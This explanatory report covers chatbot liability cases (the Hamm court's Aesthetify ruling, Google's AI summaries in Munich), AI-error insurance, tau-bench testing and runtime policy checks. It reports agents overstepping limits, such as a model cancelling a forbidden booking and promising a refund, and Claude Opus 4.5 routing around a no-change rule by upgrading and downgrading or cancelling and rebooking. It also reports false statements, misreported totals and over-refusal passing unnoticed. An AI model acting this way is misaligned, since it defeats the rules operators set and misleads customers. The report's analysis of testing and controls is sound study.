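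Once the alarm goes off, staff can check whether the complaints began after a recent release, much as Cursor's users did when they went back to version 0.48.7. While engineers investigate, the company can stop the bot from explaining the symptom and have it send a notice written by a person instead. The company can also search past tickets for customers who received a false explanation and send them a correction before they act on it.

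The first forum user had been getting logged out for about a week before posting. If support tickets built up at a similar pace, an alarm could have alerted Anysphere days before a Reddit thread did. But it would have taken several tickets to set off the alarm, and the earliest customers would still have received Sam's made-up answers. Posting just one of those answers publicly could have caused the same trouble.

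## A German clinic's chatbot and its doctors' titles

A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify GmbH, a German beauty clinic, falsely told users that the clinic's two managing directors were medical specialists. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated those answers as the clinic's own misleading advertising and prohibited them. As with Cursor's support bot, the company had never written down the false claim. The clinic had changed the chatbot soon after the first complaint, and the court used that change as evidence against the clinic.

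### Three questions about two doctors

The directors treat patients themselves and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), they are social media personalities with their own reality show. Both are doctors, but neither is a *Facharzt*, a doctor who has completed recognised specialist training and passed an examination.

On 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions about Rick and Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. When asked which specialist title they held, it said both were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When asked only whether they were specialists, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. The first title resembles a real one that neither doctor held, and the other two do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

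A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent the clinic a warning letter. It wanted a signed promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty for any breach, and €260 for the letter. The clinic switched the chatbot off at once and had it reworked. On 23 April the clinic admitted that the answers were false and called them a "regrettable technical oversight". But it did not sign or pay, and the association sued.

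### A false answer from correct text

The clinic told the court that an outside firm, Curia Consulting, had built and configured the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs. The association said it had no knowledge of this, and the court did not need to decide whether it was true. Both sides agreed that those texts contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications.

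"Trained" is probably the wrong word, because a few web pages are too little text to train a model to write fluent German, and the clinic said the texts were in a vector database, which is used for retrieval. It stores each passage as a long list of numbers, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts a user's question in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest.

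The chatbot's search may have returned passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic, some of whom had since left, were specialists in plastic surgery or dermatology. A question about Rick, Nick and plastic surgery would resemble both a passage about a colleague's title and one about Rick and Nick. If the search returned both, the model's input contained the names, the title and a question that connected them. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes generated text as combining fragments with unrelated contents. This explanation is a conjecture, because the court did not establish which passages the search returned, but it does not require a mistake in the source text.

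The website also did not say that Rick and Nick were not specialists, so the search could not find that information. Few businesses list the qualifications their staff do not have. The model had to infer this from what the website left out, and it seems to have guessed instead. Its first answer repeated the title in the question, and the other two joined the word "specialists" to phrases that any beauty clinic might use. The first wrong answer was probably still in the text the model received with the later questions, which would have made another "yes" more likely.

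A grounding check that tested who held the title should have caught all three answers. A check that looked only for similar wording might have matched the claim to a colleague's real title and accepted it.

### Whose statement it was

German unfair competition law prohibits misleading "commercial acts", which it defines as a person's conduct. The clinic argued that the answers were not its own conduct, since the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no human had decided on any particular answer. The clinic also argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the errors.

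The court replied that people also act through technical means. It relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that generated contracts from customers' inputs. No human took part in generating a contract, but the federal court still treated it as the act of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges likewise saw the chatbot as a technical means by which the clinic communicated with potential patients.

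The court acknowledged that the contract generator assembled text that people had written beforehand, whereas nobody at the clinic had written "specialists in aesthetic treatments". But it answered that both systems handled each request without human help and drew on material supplied to them. This doesn't fully address the difference, because a generator of that kind can choose the wrong clause but cannot write a new one.

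The court's other, stronger reason was that people at the clinic and its contractor had decided to run this chatbot, configured as it was, on the clinic's website, even if no person decided on its individual answers. Rivers reasoned similarly about Air Canada's chatbot, as did LG München I (2026), a Munich court, about Google's AI search summaries. The law firm Härting reduces the Hamm test to two conditions: the company must be responsible for the tool and able to exert sufficient influence over it.

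The clinic also argued that it had breached no duty of care because it had no reason to expect the false answers. The court held that this duty concerns businesses that enable other people's violations, such as the operator of an online marketplace, and that a chatbot is not another person. It added that the clinic would have lost even if the duty had applied, because people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know how well qualified the doctor is, and the clinic itself advertised its other doctors' titles.

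The judges did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a loaded question. They found that none of the three questions in this case was loaded. That is debatable for the second question, which assumed that the doctors had a specialist title, although the chatbot's previous answer had included that claim.

DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German cases as a sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault. That description fits the German case better. Moffatt had to show carelessness, reliance and a loss, while the association could get an injunction without showing any of these. It only had to show that the false statement could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

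The clinic's last defence was that users know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctor's profile, which was accurate. The court rejected this, saying that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It cited no evidence for this, but added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust. A notice that the user is talking to an AI system may therefore protect a company less against this kind of claim than Sookman expects it to in a negligence case.

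### The repair as proof of control

The court found that the clinic had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. It cited as evidence that the clinic had the chatbot reprogrammed without difficulty after the complaint.

This is sound evidence that the clinic controlled the system as a whole. The clinic could instruct the chatbot, filter its output and switch it off. The evidence is poor support for the claim that the clinic controlled any particular answer on 3 April, since a company can block an error after hearing about it without having been able to predict it. But the court understood attribution to require only control of the system. The power to switch the chatbot off might have been enough, and nearly every deployer has that power, so the condition of "sufficient influence" may exclude very few companies.

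The court's second argument from the repair is less convincing. It reasoned that because the fix was easy, the clinic could reasonably have made it before launch. But the complaint had identified a single topic to fix, which the clinic would have had to think of itself before launch. Härting considers it virtually impossible to foresee every response. The court's conclusion holds for specialist titles because patients were so likely to ask about them. It would not hold for an unlikely question, such as whether one of the doctors had played professional football.

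In practice, a German company has little reason to avoid correcting its chatbot for fear that the repair will be used as evidence, since an uncorrected chatbot would go on producing violations. American federal courts have a rule to avoid discouraging repairs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of a later repair to prove negligence but allows it to prove control, if the defendant disputes control. The Hamm court's first use of the repair would probably satisfy that rule, but its second might not.

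### Testing the filter

The repair added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt", and a keyword filter that suppressed the word in replies. According to the judgment, the chatbot could no longer make the disputed kind of statement.

Whether that is true depends on how the filter matched words, which the judgment does not describe. A filter that matched only the exact letters "Facharzt" would have stopped none of the three false answers, because all three used the plural, *Fachärzte*, which is spelled with an *ä*. An instruction triggered by the same exact letters would have applied only to the second question, which contained the compound "Facharzttitel" (specialist title).

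A careful programmer would probably have noticed this and listed every form of the word. The table compares the two versions on hypothetical replies, assuming the filter blocks the whole reply.

| Possible reply | True? | Exact letters "Facharzt" | All forms of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rick und Nick sind Fachärzte" (are specialists) | No | Passes | Blocked |
| "Rick ist Facharzt" (is a specialist) | No | Blocked | Blocked |
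| Rick and Nick have completed further training in plastic surgery, phrased without the word | No | Passes | Passes |
| "Rick und Nick sind keine Fachärzte" (are not specialists) | Yes | Passes | Blocked |
| A male colleague is "Facharzt" for plastic surgery | Yes, if he holds the title | Blocked | Blocked |
| A female colleague is "Fachärztin" for dermatology | Yes, if she holds the title | Passes | Blocked |

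The wider filter would have stopped the original errors, but it misses the same claim when it is worded differently. It would also pass an answer in English, or a bare "yes" when a user asks whether Rick and Nick are specialists. The prompt instruction could prevent some of these answers, because a model can respond to a question's meaning as well as its spelling, but it only makes a neutral answer more likely.

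The wider filter also blocks every true answer in the table. Patients could no longer learn from the chatbot which doctors were specialists, although the court had stressed how much they want to know this. Blocking the word is reasonable for a few days while the clinic prepares a better fix, but a permanent block would make the chatbot useless on this subject.

A short staff list would work better. It would give each doctor's recognised title, or "none", and the software would copy the entry into the reply. Unlike the website, the list would show when a doctor has no recognised title. The filter could then compare any title in a draft with the named doctor's entry and pass unclear cases to a person. In a part of Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) that covers the judgment, the lawyer Marian Klingebiel recommends a similar combination of topic filters, human review, monitoring and spot checks.

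The clinic could also test how well the repair works. Suppose it asks the chatbot 300 varied questions about qualifications and gets no false answers. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The clinic could then be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided its questions resemble those patients ask. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 questions with no false answers.

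### The orders and the appeal

The court prohibited the clinic from describing its directors as specialists in any of the three ways the chatbot had. The first prohibition does not apply if they complete the training. Each culpable breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention, which the directors would serve. The defendant was the company, although DLA Piper's headline states that the court held the doctors liable. The company must also pay the €260, with interest, and the costs of the case.

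The injunction was still necessary after the repair because, under German law, one violation creates a presumption that the company will repeat it. Usually only a promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption. The clinic refused to sign one, which turned a €260 demand into a lawsuit. But signing was also risky, because the clinic might have owed the penalty if the chatbot made the same mistake again.

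The injunction did not depend on whether the clinic was at fault, but a fine does, because it requires a culpable breach. If the chatbot invents a specialist title again, it will matter how well the clinic fixed the problem. The clinic would look careless if its filter had missed the plural of a title, but it might not if the chatbot failed once in an unusual way after thorough testing.

The judgment is not final. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raises new questions about attribution, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper wrote in June that the case "remains on appeal". There was no reported ruling from the federal court by early December 2026, and *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a November article on the risks for insurance brokers, still cited the Hamm judgment as the authority. If the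 federal court disagrees about attribution, the association's case could fail even though the chatbot's answers were false.

### Recovering the cost from the supplier

The clinic had hired an outside firm to set up the chatbot, but the court treated the firm's setup decisions as the clinic's because Germany's unfair competition law makes a company answer for violations by those it commissions. A 2025 California law, AB 316, restricts a related defence. According to DLA Piper, it stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence that others share the blame (comparative fault).

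The clinic could still try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract. German law generally lets a customer who orders custom software demand that the supplier fix defects, and claim damages if the supplier was at fault. Here the damages might include legal costs and the price of the letter.

The difficult part would be showing that the false answers were a defect. A supplier can say that all language models make some mistakes and that it never promised otherwise. The clinic could cite the court's finding that the risk of an invented title should have been obvious to the clinic or its contractor. But the clinic would also have to show that the supplier's work caused the false answers, which would be awkward after it argued in Hamm that nobody could tell what caused them.

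A better contract would avoid much of this argument. The supplier can promise that the chatbot will state no qualification missing from the staff list, which both sides can test before launch and which is easier to enforce than a general promise of accuracy. The contract can also set a deadline for fixing faults, require the supplier to keep records of conversations, and specify who pays for warning letters and lawsuits. A small clinic buying a standard product may not be able to negotiate such terms. Even a generous promise of reimbursement is worth little if the contract caps the supplier's liability at a few months' fees.

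### What an insurer might pay

Older business insurance policies rarely mention AI, so they may cover a chatbot's mistake simply because nothing excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are now replacing it with explicit exclusions or, less often, explicit cover.

The most influential exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an American organisation that writes standard policy forms. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, the ordinary business insurance against injury, property damage and some other harms, such as libel. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text. That definition would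 cover a chatbot built on a language model but not a purely scripted one. The forms may matter outside the United States too, since Insurance News reports that most insurers worldwide use ISO's expertise on policy wording.

General liability insurance would probably have done little for Aesthetify anyway, because nobody was injured and the false statements were about its own doctors. The exclusion could have mattered if a patient had chosen Dr. Rick because of the invented title and had been injured in the procedure. The insurer could then have argued that the injury arose out of the chatbot's answer.

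Errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional services, fits a chatbot's work more closely. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for those protecting company directors. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion covers creating or communicating content with AI, which would rule out almost any claim about a chatbot's answer.

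It is less clear how many companies have such exclusions. In July 2026 the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but that some might charge extra for the risk instead. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both kinds of policy and that most clients had not checked theirs.

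A company can also hold several insurance policies and still have no cover, because cover usually depends on the legal claim rather than the technology. The same invented title could lead to a claim for misleading advertising, negligence or physical injury, and each might fall under a different policy with its own exclusions. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but it mainly covers events such as data breaches, not liability for what an AI system tells a customer.

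In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began selling a policy specifically for chatbot errors, developed by the startup Armilla. It pays legal fees and compensation, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. A broker quoted in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* said that a general technology policy covering $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related losses. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and improved its cover for AI agents, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026).

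However, Armilla said the original policy would have covered Air Canada's loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that the policy was designed for systems whose performance declines over time, for example because the world has changed since their training.

That condition would be a problem for a clinic like Aesthetify, whose chatbot may have been wrong about the doctors from its first day. Suppose an insurer accepts a chatbot that answers 95% of test questions correctly. One invented title would be among the 5% of errors that both sides expected, while a drop to 85% accuracy might trigger payment. The clinic would need test results from the start of the policy to prove a drop.

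## Simulated customer service as a test of rule-following

An insurer that pays out when a chatbot gets worse needs to measure how often the chatbot is wrong, and so does a company choosing an agent. The best-known tests for customer service are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released the first in 2024. It puts an agent through simulated conversations with customers and checks whether the agent followed a company's written rules.

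### Two models and a database

In each task, one language model plays a customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent under test has a written policy and can read and change the company's database only through a set of tools. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the retail part of the test has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of its 15 tools can change the data.

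When the conversation ends, a program scores it. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, continuously runs the airline part of *τ²-Bench* and explains its scoring on a page about the benchmark. The program carries out the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

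In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy booking made more than 24 hours earlier. The policy forbids this, so the database should not change. In one run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run, it cited the 24-hour rule and refused.

In another task, the agent must downgrade five business-class bookings and report the total saving. GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but told the customer the total was $14,965, when it was $23,553. It scored zero for the task, which seems fair, since a real customer would have expected the wrong amount.

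### The chance of succeeding every time

A model that sometimes refuses a forbidden cancellation and sometimes grants it is a problem for a company with thousands of customers. The τ-bench tests therefore report pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Programming tests often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That measure suits programmers, who can discard bad drafts, but customers can't discard a conversation in which the model gave them the wrong refund.

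To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average the result over all tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts and *k* is 2. There are six possible pairs of attempts and three contain no failure, which gives 3/6, or 50%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, a method that overestimates on average because squaring inflates lucky results more than it deflates unlucky ones.

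An agent with a 90% chance of success at each attempt has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding at all eight attempts (pass^8). In Sierra's first results, from 2024, even agents built on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%.

The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeded at nine tasks in ten and always failed at the tenth, its average and its pass^8 would both be 90%. An average of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%. A company should prefer the higher figure. When the agent always fails at the same tasks, the company can find them and send them to staff, whereas failures scattered across every kind of request are hard to find by testing.

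Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. In one set-up of a 2026 test, GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 24.7% and a pass^4 of 13.4%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^4 would have been only about 0.4%, so it must have solved some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never.

### From airline tickets to a bank's rulebook

Sierra has extended the test twice. In 2025, τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair. In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a fictional bank whose rules the agent has to look up. The current collection, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026).

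The scores below come from several testers. OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* report their own runs. Anthropic tested one of its own Claude models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists scores that developers published.

| Part of the test | Tasks | A recent high score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 80.0%, GPT-5.1 | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Retail | 114 | 88.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
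| Telecom | 114 | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM Stats, 2026 |
| Banking | 97 | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis, December 2026 |

These numbers are not a ranking of models. OpenRouter uses a Google model as the customer, while Anthropic used one of its own and gave the agent extra instructions about known mistakes. OpenRouter warns that changing the simulated customer changes the scores. The airline part has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two points. OpenRouter's twelve best results there lie within about two points of each other, and repeated runs of a single model often vary by as much.

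The bank is the most realistic part for a company whose agent relies on retrieval. Its rules and product details fill 698 documents, and a task requires 18.6 of them on average. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't carry out the action. Shi and colleagues found that the best agent at launch, using GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt.

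Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the tasks. Companies can therefore expect only limited help from a single authoritative policy text, though one would probably have helped Air Canada.

Some of the mistakes are ones that trainee support staff also make. In one task, the system shows that a customer's dispute over a card payment is still under review. The customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents pay without checking. In another, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handle the requests in the order the customer makes them.

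Agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from May 2026, reported a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and by December the best score was 51.3%. Sierra also reported that pass^4 had more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The increase is smaller when measured from 13.4%, the best pass^4 in the original paper, which GPT-5.2 reached with a different search method. Some of the later improvement may have come from corrections to the test, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in August to a version that fixed grading errors.

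Sierra found that weaker agents often took the right actions and then added others the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a request for a replacement card. The database check catches this because any extra change makes the final state wrong.

### What a high score leaves out

The database check is much less useful for detecting an invented policy. In the cancellation task, the correct final state is an unchanged database, and the agent doesn't have to say anything in particular. An agent that turned every customer away would pass, and so would one that refused and added that the airline never accepts cancellations, or that the customer could appeal for a $50 fee. The task file does specify that the agent should refuse, but OpenRouter notes that no model reads the conversation to check.

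An agent that invents something can fail a task for another reason. In a task that called for a $5,244 refund, a small Llama model quoted a made-up refund of $200. It scored zero because the database was wrong and its messages did not include the figure 5244. A false statement about baggage in the same conversation would not have changed the score.

Two of the 97 bank tasks come closer, because they check that the agent does not make up missing information. When Shi and colleagues removed all the documents, the average score fell to about 2% rather than zero because of these tasks. Two out of 97 is also about 2%, so the models may have passed both nearly every time. That would be encouraging, but two tasks are far too few to predict what an agent would do about headphones in an opened box.

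A company can fill this gap by writing its own test questions that its policy does not answer, accepting only replies that admit this or pass the question to staff, and having someone read the conversations. It would need many such questions, for the same reason that the German clinic would have needed hundreds about its doctors' titles. Tests of confidentiality need another design, because an agent can show data to the wrong person without changing the database.

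A public test also becomes less informative as its tasks circulate. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a page from a university project that compares agents, reports that the project withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples given to the agent included tasks from the test.

### The upgrade that the answer key missed

Some of the answer keys are wrong or at least debatable. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights, and a distressed customer wanted to move a flight by two days. The answer key listed refusal as the correct response.

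Another rule lets basic economy passengers "change cabin without changing the flights", so the model proposed upgrading the customer to ordinary economy, for a higher fare, and then moving the flight. The test scored this as a failure, although the policy allows flight changes on economy tickets.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the answer "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic's technical report on the model, published at the same time, is less favourable and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. The report also describes a version in which the model could then move the customer back to the cheaper cabin, and another in which it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

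An employee at a ticket desk might well offer the upgrade alone, since a customer who pays the economy fare gets the flexibility that comes with it. Moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards is harder to defend, because it would leave the rule against changes with almost no effect. The model combined the airline's own rules in a way the airline had not considered, rather than inventing a policy.

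Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. It also corrected various faults in the airline tasks and sent the corrections to the test's maintainers. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% on the original tasks to 87.8% on the corrected ones, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but outsiders have found many faults too. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy.

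The maintainers have since revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) had independently identified seven tasks with loopholes or conflicts, all of which were among the 29. But the paper notes that the revisions changed the customers' instructions or the answer keys, not the ambiguous policy text. Anyone who writes a new task will still have to guess what that text means.

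*PolicyBank* (2026) uses such faults to test whether an agent can learn where a written policy differs from what the company wanted. Where an answer key contradicts the policy, it treats the key as the company's intention and the policy as a flawed attempt to write it down. *DRIP-R* (2026) builds its tasks on ambiguous return policies and had three experts say which outcomes were possible in a sample of ten. Both designs are closer to ordinary business than a test with one right answer, because a company often discovers what its policy means only when a customer asks for something unexpected.

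### Checking the refund before it happens

A test can estimate how often an agent will break a rule, but a company also wants to stop the agent when it does. Several controls act outside the model, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. An airline refunds tickets only within 90 days of purchase. A customer who bought a ticket on 1 March asks for a refund on 5 June, 96 days later, and says she bought it "about three months ago". The agent decides to grant the refund.

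The most direct control is a few lines of code between the agent and the payment system. When the agent calls the refund tool, the code takes the purchase date from the booking record, calculates that 96 days have passed and blocks the call, regardless of the model's reasoning or what the customer said about the dates. A similar check would have stopped agents at the fictional bank from paying out on disputes that were still under review.

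The code produces the same result every time it is given the same rule and records. It can still wrongly block a payment if the record is wrong or the programmer left out an exception, such as flights the airline cancelled. The agent also needs a useful error message. In one OpenRouter run, a tool rejected a booking because the payments did not add up, and the agent repeated the same call dozens of times until the test cut it off. The software should pass the case to a person after two or three rejections.

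Some rules depend on what happened earlier. Each step of Claude's upgrade was permitted, so a check that examined one call at a time would have allowed it. To block the upgrade, the code would have needed a record that the booking began as basic economy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, to check each proposed tool call against a reviewed policy, trusted records and the agent's earlier actions. Its guarantees depend on the formal policy and the records being correct.

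A check on tool calls cannot catch a false statement that an agent makes without calling a tool. Air Canada's chatbot needed no tool to mislead Moffatt, and Cursor's bot needed none to invent a device limit. The check also misses an agent that wrongly refuses a customer a refund on day 60, because the agent never calls the refund tool.

### Checking the reply against the text

A grounding check can cover some of these cases by using a second model to compare each claim in the draft with the retrieved passages. If the agent writes that customers have 120 days to claim a refund, the check should find that the policy allows only 90 and hold the reply back. Unlike the clinic's keyword filter, the check can recognise the same claim in different words.

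The customer with the 96-day-old ticket is a harder case. Suppose the draft says that she qualifies for a refund because the airline refunds tickets within 90 days. The policy does allow refunds within 90 days, so a model that checks the draft against the policy alone may approve it. To catch the error, the model also needs the purchase date and has to count the days correctly.

It may also approve a rule from the wrong document. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) found that retrieved examples sometimes made agents worse on the retail tasks, because the right to return an item depends on the order's status, the type of item and the time elapsed. An example that matches on only two of these introduces the wrong rule. Similarly, if the airline allows 120 days for business-class tickets and the search returns that page, the page supports a claim of 120 days even though this customer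 flew in economy.

### Turning the rule into logic

A third approach translates the policy into formulas and uses a program called a solver to reason with them. Amazon sells a version called Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, this kind of system uses a language model to write the policy as rules in a standard solver format, and keeps a plain-language version of each rule beside the formal one.

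The refund rule needs two variables, the number of days since purchase and whether the customer is entitled to a refund. The formula is

*refund* ↔ (*days* ≤ 90),

where the double arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. When the agent drafts its reply to the customer, a model translates the reply into the same variables: *days* = 96 and *refund* = true. The solver finds that these values and the formula can't all be true, so the software rejects the reply. It never has to judge whether the wording resembles the policy.

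The table shows how the three controls would handle some other mistakes under the same rule.

| The agent's mistake | Check on the tool call | Grounding check | Logic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the limit is 120 days | Nothing to examine | Should reject it | Should reject it |
| Pays on day 96 and writes only "Done" | Blocks the payment | Little to examine | Little to examine |
| Tells a customer on day 60 that no refund is due | Nothing to examine | May miss it without the purchase date | Rejects it if it has the date |
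| Applies the 90-day rule after the airline cut the limit to 60 but updated nothing | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

When Amazon made its checks generally available in August 2025, it advertised verification accuracy of "up to 99%". The figure is Amazon's own and describes a best case. A single percentage doesn't show how many errors the check misses or how many correct answers it blocks, and a company needs to know both.

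Suppose, generously, that a check correctly classifies 99% of both wrong and correct answers, and that 1% of an agent's answers are wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the check catches 99 of them. It also blocks 99 of the 9,900 correct answers, so half of its alarms are false. Staff could easily review 198 alarms, but if the check wrongly blocked 5% of correct answers, they would have to review 495 false alarms along with the same 99 real ones. The same arithmetic applies to grounding checks. A company should therefore measure both error rates on its own conversations before deciding whether an alarm blocks a reply or only sends it to a person.

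### Where the translation can fail

The solver's reasoning is reliable, but it starts from formulas that a model or a person wrote. "Refunds are available within 90 days" could mean that every customer who asks in time gets one, which is the formula above. It could also mean only that nobody gets one later:

*refund* → (*days* ≤ 90).

The single arrow means that a refund requires a recent purchase, but not that a recent purchase guarantees a refund. Under this formula, the solver still rejects a promise of a refund on day 96, but it no longer flags an agent that refuses a refund on day 60, so the check protects only the airline.

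The model also has to translate the agent's reply. Each conversation needs a new translation, which nobody reviews. If the model takes "about three months ago" as 90 days, the solver will correctly conclude from that figure that the customer qualifies. The software should take the date from the booking record here too.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that converts an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for stating who may do what. A separate program enforces the rules. An ordinary program tests the draft rules for bad syntax, contradictions and rules that have no effect. It can't tell whether a valid rule means the same as the original sentence, so another language model checks that. Only this last check would catch a rule that allows 90 days where the policy allows 60.

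People are not very good at reading formal rules, which limits human review as a safeguard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the rules that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of their user study, reviewers judged changes to such rules correctly only 39% of the time, compared with 93% when a tool described in plain language which requests a rule allowed.

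The descriptions must be accurate, and a language model alone does not ensure that. Vatsa and colleagues found that models explained rules fluently but could not reliably reason about the rules' exact meaning, even when working from their own explanations. Their tool therefore derives a description mathematically, uses a model to simplify it, and measures how closely the simpler version matches the rule. If the match is too poor, the reviewer sees the original description. A company that relies on a plain-language version beside each formula should ask whether anything checks that the two agree.

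The airline can also test the formula with concrete cases. The person responsible for its refund policy could decide what should happen to a request made on day 90, a request that arrives on day 89 but isn't read until day 92, and a ticket bought in March and reissued in May. If the formula gives a different answer, the translation is wrong. If the person can't decide, the policy is unclear, and the airline should rewrite it before an agent has to interpret it for a customer.

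## Google's AI search summaries and two Munich publishers

Air Canada, Cursor and the German clinic all ran chatbots that made false statements about their own business. In January 2026, Google displayed AI-written search summaries that accused two other companies, a Munich publisher and its subsidiary, of running scams. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court (LG München I) ordered Google to stop making most of the accusations. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, a comment on a University of Oxford law blog, that the court's theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

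### The searches and the complaints

The parent company owns 12 publishing brands and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam".

A search for both words on 20 January 2026 produced a summary that began with "Yes". According to the text reproduced by LG München I, the summary described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps. It claimed that customers unknowingly ended up in paid subscriptions and that the firm used several names to make itself harder to identify. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second search on 26 January again produced a "Yes" and added the accusation that the firm billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls many of them could not remember.

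On 2 February the publishers' lawyer sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by email, demanding that it promise to stop and accept a penalty if it broke that promise. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form. The publishers complained again through the form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

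Some time before the court ruled, the summaries changed and began warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

### How two firms became one

The January summaries confused Verlagshaus24 with a similarly named firm, Medienverlag24, treating the two names as belonging to the same company. They also tied the publishers to a third company. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with either firm, and Google produced no evidence of one. The court did not rule on whether the accusations against those firms were justified. Both summaries cited an article in which a law firm warned about another business, but the article did not mention the publishers.

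The court did not examine how the software made the mistake, but retrieval may have caused it, as it may have caused the clinic chatbot's error. A lawyer's warning about a firm with a similar name would match a search for "Verlagshaus24" and "scam" quite well, and the model may have treated the warning as being about the same company.

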